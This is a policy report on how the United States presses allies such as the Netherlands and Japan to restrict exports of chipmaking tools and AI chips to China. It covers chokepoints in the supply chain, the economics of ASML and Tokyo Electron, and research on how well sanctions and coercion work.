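# How governments have pressed their allies to restrict technology exports, and what the record means for AI compute

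## Technology export controls and why they depend on allies

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments use these rules mostly to keep militarily useful technology from rivals. The United States has had them in peacetime since the 1940s, at first against the Soviet Union and its partners and more recently against China. Since 2018, it has worked to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips. Throughout this history, companies in allied countries have made some of the same technology and wanted to sell it, so the United States has spent more than seventy years pressing its allies to restrict their own exports, through argument and threats. This report examines how well each kind of pressure has worked and what the record means for the chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on.

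In this report, the sender is the state that applies the pressure, usually the United States. The ally is the friendly state under pressure, whether or not it has a defence treaty with the sender. The target is the rival that the sender wants to keep from getting the technology.

### Licences, lists and named buyers

Most of the technology in dispute is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A fast computer, for example, can forecast the weather or simulate a warhead. Controls on dual-use exports are expensive because they stop sales to civilian customers as well as military ones, and a government can seldom tell from the product alone which kind of customer is buying it.

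In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) lists questions an exporter has to answer, including what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

To classify an item, the exporter looks for it on the control list, a catalogue of goods, software and know-how with a technical description and a code for each entry. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security guide for exporters, the digit 3 stands for electronics and the letter B for test, inspection and production equipment, so the code for a chipmaking machine begins with 3B. Most commercial products are not on the list. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, says these generally need no licence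 unless they are going to an embargoed country, a suspect buyer or a forbidden use.

A licence is the government's permission to make a controlled export. Officials can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and much of their work is finding out whether the buyer is honest. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, published by the US National Academies in 1987, describes the usual methods. Officials may ask the buyer's government to certify that the goods will stay in the country. They may also visit the buyer before granting the licence or after the goods arrive, demand a written statement of the intended use, and check the buyer's name against a list of people known to have passed goods on to unauthorised destinations.

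American law gives these officials a great deal of freedom. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace this to the Export Control Act of 1949, which let the executive branch decide what to control and largely exempted its decisions from public comment and court review. A president can therefore tighten or relax controls quickly and use them in bargaining. In July 2025, for example, the United States dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

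Besides listing controlled items, a government can restrict sales to a particular buyer, whatever that buyer plans to do with the goods. The United States does this through its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom nobody may export listed dual-use items, and some other items, without a licence. China has a similar instrument, and in April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American entities. It has since suspended that ban, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), though exporters must still apply for a licence.

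Each method has its own loopholes. A company banned by name can get around the ban by changing its name or owner. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some of its research teams and designs to Honor too. The United States did not list Honor, which went back to dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this kind of loophole by extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

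A manufacturer can get around a control list by redesigning its product. When the United States restricted two of Nvidia's best AI chips in October 2022, the company made versions for China that stayed under the limit by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of them for its language model. The United States restricted those versions a year after the first controls.

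### Why a ban fails when an ally sells the same product

Suppose only two companies make a certain laser, one in the sender's country and one in an ally's. Each year the target buys 60 lasers from the sender's company and 40 from the ally's. The sender then bans its company from selling the laser to the target. The ally's company hires more workers and sells the target 100 a year. The target still gets as many lasers as before, the sender's company has lost 60 sales a year, and the ally's company has extra money to design a better laser.

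This replacement of one country's supplies with another's is called backfilling, and it can be partial. If the ally's company could make only 70 lasers for the target, the target would be 30 short and would probably pay more for the ones it got. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) describes controls on goods with foreign suppliers as less effective, rather than ineffective. Over time, controls may also lead foreign buyers to see American suppliers as unreliable, and to look for others or learn to make the product themselves. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that this had happened with space technology, where strict controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build industries that competed with America's. Some analysts dispute that finding.

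If the ally joins the ban on the laser, its company loses 40 sales a year, while the whole alliance shares any gain in security. If the ally stays out, its company gains 60 sales a year. An ally may therefore fear the target and still prefer that other countries give up the sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, describes the present dispute over China in a similar way. It says that restrictions work only if all the countries act together, and that none wants to be the first to give up so large a market.

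In that dispute, the real counterpart to the laser is maintenance. American companies may not maintain the machines they have sold to China's advanced chip factories, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The article covers a 2026 US bill that would press both countries to match American rules. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, complains that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". Since the request would serve both American security and American market share, allies have reason to wonder which is driving it.

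Even a sender with no foreign competitors needs some help, since a buyer in a friendly country can resell the goods to the target.

### Ways to press an ally

Leverage is the ability to impose a loss on another state or firm, or to withhold a benefit from it. A sender has five main ways to use it on an ally:

- It can withhold aid, as Congress threatened to do in 1951 to any country that would not help to restrict strategic exports to the Soviet Union.
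- It can claim legal control over goods that foreigners make with its technology, and forbid their sale as if they were its own.
- It can close its market to the ally's products, or to those of a particular company.
- It can cut defence ties, for instance by ending a joint weapons project or refusing to share military technology.
- It can offer a side payment, a benefit that the ally receives in return for adopting the control.

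The sender also has to decide whether to press the ally's government or its companies. Pressing the government is meant to change the ally's own law, which then binds every company in the country. The sender can instead bypass the government, as the United States did in 2020 when it extended its rules to any company, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Such a company had to weigh Huawei's business against its access to American suppliers, whatever its own government thought.

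*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Under a separate set of penalties, foreign companies and individuals who take part in evasion may be added to the Entity List or placed under a temporary export ban.

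The 1987 panel of the National Academies found that America's main partners resented its attempts to go around their governments by claiming authority over goods already in their territory, and would not help enforce those claims. The panel also doubted that the claims did much good, because officials in Washington were unlikely to deter a bad sale that an ally's own officials could not, and because the allies made equally sophisticated products of their own. The second reason is weaker today wherever an ally's company cannot make its product without American tools.

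Governments usually combine persuasion and coercion when they press allies to restrict exports. A sender persuades an ally by changing its view of the danger, for example by sharing intelligence on what the target does with the technology. It coerces an ally by making it worse off if it refuses, without changing that view. Side payments fall somewhere between, because they also work through the ally's incentives, but an ally that declines one is no worse off than before. A sender may also restrict its own companies first to show that it is willing to bear a loss. The United States did this with chipmaking tools in October 2022, and reports that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar limits followed a few months later.

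Allies often share part of the aim of the country pressing them, so their agreement does not prove that pressure works. The National Academies panel observed that nobody in the Western alliance had seriously challenged the idea that Soviet purchases of advanced dual-use technology were a military threat. The allies disagreed about how much to control and by what means. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners in CoCom, the committee in which Western states agreed their embargo lists, to stop requesting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. Their agreement alone does not show how much was due to American persuasion and how much to the invasion. Better evidence would be what an ally had planned before the pressure began, or how far the control it adopted fell short of what the other country had asked for.

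### Compute, and why governments treat it as militarily important

Compute means the chips, and the data centres built from them, on which developers train and run AI models. During training, a model learns by adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers as it works through its data. This takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done at the same time. Graphics chips, first developed for drawing images, are far better suited to this than ordinary processors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the modern era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers began to train models on graphics chips. Today's AI chips build on that idea. Training a large model takes thousands of them, connected so that they work as one machine. Running the finished model takes less work for each answer, but a popular service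 runs many copies at once, so it also needs a great many chips.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest AI data centre it knew of in mid-2026 had the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and had cost about $35 billion. Governments want to control compute partly because of this scale. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and keep from a buyer, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. And, as Sastry and colleagues stress, very few companies can perform some of the steps in making chips. However, a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any, which is why the November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered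 in China.

The military argument for controls is that general-purpose models are dual-use in an unusually broad sense. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the uses it fears, including the design of weapons of mass destruction and better conventional arms, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, a bill sponsored by U.S. Senator Ricketts, describes AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". American officials also point to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which advances in commercial technology are supposed to serve the armed forces, and which makes a promise of civilian use hard to verify. But not every military use of AI depends on huge data centres. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models could be dangerous too, and limits on large-scale compute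 would do little to stop those.

### Three tests of success

Pressure on an ally can be judged by whether the ally adopted the control, whether its firms obeyed, and whether the control held the target back. It can pass one of these tests and fail the next. An ally may adopt a restriction it does not believe in and then enforce it laxly, which the National Academies panel thought likely whenever a single CoCom member could block the removal of an outdated item from the list. Or the ally's firms may obey while the target finds another supplier or builds its own industry. In 2014, well before the recent American controls, China adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of chipmaking by 2030, so some of its progress would have come without the controls.

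Export controls can be useful even if they only delay the target. Wallerstein and Snyder explain that NATO decided in the early 1950s to offset the larger Soviet forces with better weapons, since matching their numbers was neither affordable nor desirable. That strategy required the West to keep its technology from the Soviet Union and to keep inventing. A country with this strategy benefits from a delay of several years, provided its own companies use the time to develop new technology.

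## Identifying the allied firms and governments that AI chips depend on

Before a government asks its allies to join an export control, it has to find out which of them make the product. The list is long for AI chips. Nvidia, the American company that sells most AI chips, designs them but owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. China can already replace some of these suppliers but is far from replacing others.

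### The steps in making an AI chip

Once the design is ready, the factory builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into separate chips. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, this can take up to six months and involves hundreds of steps. Most of them belong to a cycle that the factory repeats for every layer. One machine deposits a film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. The lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the photoresist through a mask, which works like a stencil. After the factory bakes and develops the photoresist, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material, leaving the circuit pattern. Inspection machines check the work along the way, because a slightly misplaced line can ruin a chip.

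An AI processor also needs very fast memory. While a model is running, its internal numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that how fast data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large a model can be and how fast it can respond. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and the HBM on a common base with very short connections.

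| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Concentration | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (US) | Nvidia sells most AI chips | Huawei, Cambricon |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML has the whole market | None on the market |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | ASML sells nearly all | SMEE, on a very small scale |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Three companies lead | AMEC, Naura |
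| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | KLA has more than half | Small firms |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan) | Japanese firms supply most advanced grades | Mainly older grades |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC had about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | SK Hynix had more than half in 2025 | CXMT, mainly in ordinary memory |
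| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads for AI chips | JCET, Tongfu |

The United States could control chip design and much of the inspection equipment alone. It needs Japan for etching tools and photoresist, South Korea for most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Taiwan for fabrication, and the Netherlands above all for lithography.

### How lithography machines print fine patterns

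ASML describes the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the lenses or mirrors gather and focus the light. k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot physically fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. To make finer patterns, a manufacturer therefore has to shorten the wavelength, raise the numerical aperture or lower k₁.

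The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. An immersion machine keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, from about 0.93 in a dry machine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which they make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Their numerical aperture is lower, at 0.33 in the standard machines and 0.55 in the newest, known as High-NA, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it. With k₁ at 0.3, the formula gives about 43 nanometres for DUV immersion, 12 for standard EUV and 7 for High-NA.

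A factory without EUV can still get below 43 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times, which is called multiple patterning. If a chip needs a line every 45 nanometres and the machine can print one only every 90, the factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 45 nanometres and prints the rest. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way in 2018 (the number is the name of a generation, not a measurement) and later moved the hardest layers to EUV.

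Each extra exposure takes machine time and usually another mask. It also adds a chance of error, since the new lines have to fall exactly between the old ones. If 99% of chips survive each exposure and a chip has ten difficult layers, about 90% survive with one EUV exposure per layer. With four DUV exposures per layer, or 40 in total, about 67% survive. These numbers are invented, and real factories keep theirs secret, but they show how a small error rate compounds. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that Chinese engineers accept the higher cost and lower yield of this method to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A commercial chipmaker might go bankrupt at such yields, but one with government support can keep operating.

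Multiple patterning also requires more etching and deposition for each layer, so a country without EUV needs more of the tools that Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and Lam Research sell.

### Testing whether a step is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that a buyer cannot replace quickly. Four questions help to find one:

1. How many suppliers are there, and in how many countries? The number of countries matters more for diplomacy, because each government has to agree to the control. The count should include any supplier in the target country.
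2. How many years would the target need to replace them? The relevant date is when it could produce enough machines of usable quality, which may come long after a first prototype.
3. Which parts come from somewhere else? A third country that makes an essential part can also block the product, and the target's own manufacturers may need the same part.
4. Does the product need servicing? If it does, a control can affect machines that the target already has. Otherwise it affects only future sales.

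EUV machines are the clearest case. ASML is the only manufacturer, so the Dutch government's licence decides whether China gets any. Replacing ASML would probably take many years. It introduced its present EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume production in 2018, and it says its latest light source is the result of 25 years of engineering. A Chinese company could go faster, because it knows that the method works and can hire people with experience of it. But it would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. All of ASML's lenses and mirrors come from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and ASML says its ability to do business would "effectively cease" if Zeiss stopped supplying them. Germany could therefore block EUV machines too. Servicing hardly matters for EUV machines, since the Dutch government stopped the first sale to China in 2019.

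The Dutch and Japanese governments could together close the market for DUV immersion machines, because only ASML and Nikon sell them in significant numbers. (Canon also makes DUV machines, but only dry ones.) CSIS estimates that China makes about 1% of the lithography machines it needs. FDD Action, a Washington group that supports tighter controls, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". That is fair for future sales, but China has already bought many machines. IO+ reports that China spent more than $13 billion on DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026 and that Chinese factories now run more than 300 of the machines. They also last a long time. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

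A ban on new machines would thus limit the size of China's fleet, and servicing would determine how long the fleet keeps running. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and swap parts, and that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year without these staff. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer. Parts would be harder to find than engineers, especially the lasers that produce the light, which wear out. The lasers usually come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to replace them, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. The one-year estimate is a guess, because nobody has yet tried to cut off a fleet of this size.

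There is also disagreement about how fast China could build its own DUV machines. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who thinks that Chinese lithography companies have made little progress and lack motivation. Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in the same week that the MATCH Act, the US bill to make allies match American controls, would speed up those companies' work. The two remarks are consistent, since a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse machine, but both also serve ASML's interest in continuing to sell to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, argues that China will build its own industry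 whatever ASML does and will use ASML's machines to do it.

Chinese policy gives Moolenaar's argument some support. In December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to get at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. But CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix, which have factories in China, received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. The Chinese government is evidently eager for domestic machines but does not yet have enough good ones.

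Etching and deposition tools are a much weaker chokepoint. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers an hour and China could not immediately build enough of them to replace everything that Tokyo Electron has delivered. The leading suppliers outside China are all in the United States and Japan, so only those two governments would have to agree on a ban. A joint ban would cause a shortage, probably a painful one, but it would also give the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura the customers they need to grow.

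HBM comes from three companies in two countries, so it does well on the first question. It does badly on the fourth, because a memory chip needs no maintenance and a buyer can stockpile it before a ban. On the second question, the main Chinese candidate to replace foreign suppliers is CXMT, which makes DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make HBM. CXMT relies heavily on ASML's lithography machines, according to CSIS, so a control on lithography would also slow China's attempt to replace foreign memory.

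That would also hurt buyers outside China. Memory is scarce, and CSIS reports that prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. It warns that a cut in Chinese output would push them up further, for American data centres as well as for makers of phones and computers. A government that wants to hold back Chinese AI therefore also has to consider how the same control would affect its own AI industry.

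### Dependence in both directions

American officials can put pressure on ASML because its machines contain American parts. About 80% of the bill of materials for its machines comes from outside suppliers, and two of its own factories are in the United States, in San Diego and in Wilton, Connecticut. ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego maker of light sources, in 2013, but the American factory is still subject to American export law. ASML could get at least some light sources for its DUV machines from Gigaphoton instead, but it has no second supplier of EUV light sources.

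American companies need ASML at least as much. *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand*, an Investing.com report from 2026, says Intel now uses High-NA machines to produce its Core Ultra Series 3 processors in volume. Micron uses ASML's machines to make memory, and Nvidia depends on them indirectly because TSMC uses them to print Nvidia's chips. No other company sells EUV machines. Customers are so anxious about supply that some have begun discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

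If the United States cut ASML off from Cymer's light sources, ASML could not finish its EUV machines, and Intel, TSMC and Micron would soon run short of them. A total cut-off is therefore a poor threat, since American companies would be among the first to suffer. The Netherlands could withhold machines from American customers, but ASML would then risk losing the light sources it needs to supply any customer.

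### What the toolmakers earn in China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales range from 27% to 33%. The company's annual report puts the share at 29.1% of total net sales, down from 36.1% in 2024. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, an investment research article, gives 33% as China's share of system sales, which include only new machines. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives 33% as a share of revenue, which is probably how the confusion between the two measures spread. The CSIS commentary gives 27% without a source, and that figure matches neither measure.

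ASML does not publish its Chinese service revenue there, but it can be estimated from China's shares of total sales and of system sales. *Financial performance*, another part of ASML's annual report, gives total sales of €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from systems and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades. China's 29.1% of total sales is about €9.5 billion, and its 33% of system sales is about €8.1 billion. The remaining €1.4 billion or so must be servicing and upgrades in China, a little over 4% of ASML's total sales that year. ChinaTalk's claim that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income therefore cannot be true of ASML if "income" means sales.

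ASML expects China's share of its total sales to fall to about 20% in 2026, but total sales have grown so much that the value of its sales to China has hardly changed. ASML's October forecast, as reported by 金融界, was for total sales of €44–45 billion for the year, and 20% of that is about €8.9 billion. ASML has underestimated China's share before, in July 2025, when it expected around 25% for that year.

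Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML depend on how much of its Chinese business it could keep or replace. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports a smaller loss of roughly €4.5 billion at the 2026 level of sales, about half of what ASML now earns from China. JP Morgan's worst case also includes losing up to half of ASML's revenue from servicing immersion machines. ASML could probably sell some of the machines elsewhere because demand from other countries exceeds supply, but Chinese factories buy many older models that advanced chipmakers do not need.

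Tokyo Electron has relied on China even more. Chinese customers provided about two-fifths of its sales in the financial year that ended in March 2025, compared with roughly a third at Lam Research and KLA and about 30% at Applied Materials in their 2025 financial years. Tokyo Electron has more reason than ASML to fear the MATCH Act, because its Chinese customers could switch to AMEC or Naura and might never come back.

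## Estimating whether an ally will give way

When the United States asks an ally to give up sales like those of ASML or Tokyo Electron, the ally has to compare that loss with what might happen if it refuses. In the simplest version of this comparison, the ally complies when

C < pL + S

C is the ally's loss from complying, mostly from lost sales to the target. L is the ally's loss if the sender punishes it for refusing, and p is the chance that the sender carries out the threat. S is the value of any side payment.

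Suppose that joining a control would cost an ally $2 billion, and that the sender threatens a punishment that would cost the ally $10 billion. If the ally thinks the chance of punishment is 30%, it expects to lose $3 billion by refusing, so it complies. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it expects to lose only $1 billion by refusing, so it refuses. In that case, a side payment of more than $1 billion would make complying the better choice.

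The lowest chance of punishment that makes the ally give way is (C − S)/L, or 20% in this example without a side payment. The same formula gives a rough figure for ASML. JP Morgan estimates that the MATCH Act would reduce the company's sales by about €4.5 billion a year, and losing all its Chinese business would reduce them by about €8.9 billion. A complete cut-off from American parts could threaten most of its €44–45 billion in annual sales. The threat should therefore work if the Dutch think there is more than a 10–20% chance that the United States would carry it out. Sales are a crude measure of loss, since a company that sells fewer machines also spends less on building them. But L is so much larger than C for ASML that the outcome depends mainly on whether the Dutch believe the threat.

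### Why an expensive threat is hard to believe

If an ally refuses a demand, the sender has to decide whether to carry out its threat, even though the punishment may hurt the sender too. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) describes the usual model as a game in which the sender makes a threat, the other country complies or stands firm, and if it stands firm, the sender backs down or imposes the punishment. If both sides knew everything about each other and could divide the demand into parts of any size, the sender would either make no threat or get what it wanted, so it would never have to impose a sanction and p would always be 0 or 1.

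In practice, p falls in between because the ally does not know how much the sender would gain by punishing it. The punishment might lead the ally to reverse its decision, or earn the sender a reputation for keeping its word. Suppose the ally thinks this gain could be anything from zero to $10 billion, with every value equally likely. If the punishment costs the sender $7 billion, the sender will punish only if it would gain more than that, so p is 30%. If the cost is $9 billion, p is 10%.

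A smaller threat can therefore work better than a larger one. Halving the punishment that costs the ally $10 billion and the sender $7 billion reduces those costs to $5 billion and $3.5 billion. The chance that the sender carries out the threat, p, rises to 65%, so the ally expects to lose $3.25 billion by refusing instead of $3 billion. Cutting off ASML's light sources would be extremely expensive for the United States, since American chipmakers need ASML's machines. Cutting aid, as Congress threatened to do in the Battle Act of 1951, at least saves the sender money.

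The sender's domestic politics also affect p. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) notes that American companies lobbied heavily to weaken the sanctions and that members of Congress introduced bills to end them. European governments therefore had little reason to fear that Congress would support a trade war.

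Spaulding (1991), in *German trade policy in Eastern Europe, 1890–1990*, found that Germany faced similar limits, though it looked much stronger than its neighbours. In 1929 Germany bought 31% of Poland's exports, while Poland bought only 2.5% of Germany's. But to use such an advantage, a German government also needed freedom from domestic interest groups, officials who could control trade, a belief in using trade for foreign policy, and international rules that allowed it. Spaulding finds that all four conditions were met under the Nazis and again in the early years of West Germany.

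Martin's main argument is that a country can make its threats more believable by first accepting heavy losses of its own or committing itself through an international institution. Usually one country, the sender, leads a sanctions campaign, and the others would rather let it bear the cost. The sender tries to recruit them with threats or side payments, which work only if the others believe it will follow through. If it has already accepted losses or made such a commitment, failing to keep its word would embarrass it, which political scientists call an audience cost. So a sender gains credibility by accepting heavy losses from its own export controls, as the United States did with chipmaking tools in 2022, but loses credibility when punishing the ally would be expensive.

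To test this, Martin's *Coercive cooperation* examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures went together with high levels of international cooperation. It also studied four cases in detail, including the pipeline dispute and the restrictions on high-technology sales to the Soviet Union. The statistical result could also arise because the same event, such as the invasion of Afghanistan, pushed both the leader and its allies to act. Martin's model also cannot predict how many countries will take part, partly because each country that joins seems to make others more likely to follow. If that is right, the leader may do well to start with the ally easiest to persuade.

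### Losses that are hard to price

Some of an ally's losses are political. Drezner points out that a demand to change a country's laws is a demand on its sovereignty, even when the subject is labour standards or fishing nets. A government that gives way therefore often prefers to hide this from its voters and other countries. Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, says that several governments opposed American sanctions on Iran in 2018 partly because they did not want to be seen giving way.

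It is hard to know whether to threaten an ally in public. An open ultimatum is more believable because backing down would embarrass the sender, but complying with it is also more humiliating for the ally. A private request is easier for the ally to accept, but also easier for the sender to drop.

Domestic politics can also make an ally's response depend on who bears the loss. Few people may notice if a control costs an ally $2 billion spread across many industries, but if one large employer bears the whole loss, its workers and local politicians will probably fight the control. An ally also has to consider its reputation with customers elsewhere, who may wonder whether it will stop supplying them the next time Washington asks.

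Finally, a company's calculation differs from its government's. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union told European companies not to follow them. Britain, France and Germany backed Instex, a trading system meant to keep business with Iran going, but Golub expected it to have very little practical effect. A European company with a few Iranian customers and many American ones has a low C and a high L. Its p is probably also higher than its government's, since the United States can punish one company without starting a dispute with its country. Chipmakers that supplied Huawei faced a similar choice in 2020.

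### Control over a shared network

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers an explanation of where such power over companies comes from. Many international networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Farrell and Newman add that the state needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority.

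Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used information from SWIFT to find organisations funding terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, according to a Lawfare review of a later book on the theory. Threats to exclude a country from a hub are powerful because that country can lose its connections to everyone, while everyone else loses only their connections to that country. In the formula, L is high and the sender's own cost is low.

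The theory is less helpful when the hub is in an ally's territory. SWIFT, a Belgian company, could not shut out Iran's banks until the European Union acted. ASML is also a kind of hub, and the United States has authority over some of the components it uses but not over the company. The sender must first win over the ally, which can use the hub to bargain. Farrell and Newman tested their argument on two networks, SWIFT and the internet. Those cases help explain how a hub gives a state power, but they are too few to show how often allies yield.

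Farrell and Newman also warn that states may overuse this power and that the targeted countries will respond. Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes how Iran responded in 2012 by selling gas to Turkey for lira, which Iranians used to buy gold. Couriers then carried the gold to Dubai, mostly in their hand luggage. Turkey's gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. The United States later curbed the scheme with sanctions on the precious metals trade.

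With Instex, America's allies tried to build a way around its financial power. Each workaround reduces L, so a threat that succeeds once may be weaker the next time.

### Whether friends yield more easily than rivals

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) argues that an ally is likely to concede more than a rival would under economic pressure. Giving way today may weaken a country's position in the next dispute. Rivals expect many more disputes, so they hold out even when doing so hurts them. Allies expect fewer, so they have less to lose by settling. The paradox is that governments readily sanction rivals, which rarely works, but are reluctant to sanction allies, even though sanctions would often work against them.

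This means the ally's side of the formula must also include the cost of any further demands that its concession invites. In the first example, the ally expected to lose $3 billion by refusing and $2 billion by complying. It would refuse if it thought that complying would lead to later demands costing more than $1 billion. The Netherlands has some reason to think this way about chipmaking tools. It blocked EUV machines, then restricted some DUV machines, and now faces American demands about servicing.

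Drezner's view has some statistical support. In *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) combined results from 37 studies, 24 of which considered how friendly the two countries had been beforehand, and found that sanctions were more likely to succeed between friends. However, the studies' results vary widely, and some of the apparent effect is probably due to publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (2021), an analysis of 36 studies, describes the bias as large. The advantage of pressing friends remained after Demena and van Bergeijk corrected for it, but more than two-thirds of the estimates on this point used versions of a single dataset, so they are not really independent.

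Early's study of 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 seems to point the other way. Early found that US allies were far more likely than other countries to take over trade with the sanctioned country, especially large, competitive democracies such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Companies seeking profit did most of this trade, and the alliance gave their governments political cover. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had long helped Iran get around American sanctions, and its trade with Iran grew faster after it formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. Early also found that even one country taking over trade in this way could greatly reduce the sanctions' chance of success.

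Golub objects that research like this has to allow for how much the countries would have traded without sanctions. Canada, for instance, was already an American ally and a trading partner of Cuba before the United States sanctioned Cuba in 1960. Golub therefore compared trade in years with and without sanctions, using data on 71 sanctioned countries and their trading partners from 1950 to 2006. American allies were no more likely than other countries to take advantage of the sanctions during the Cold War, but they were more likely to do so from 1992 to 2006. Among countries that did 1% of their trade with the sanctioned country, those with an American defence pact exported about 17% more to it than the others did in normal years, and about 49% more when American sanctions were in force.

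Golub suggests that allies had less reason to follow the United States once the Soviet threat had gone. If so, the cooperation of the CoCom years is a poor guide to how allies behave when they feel safe. Japan fears China and depends on American protection, so the CoCom record may be a better guide to its behaviour today than to the behaviour of a country far from any threat.

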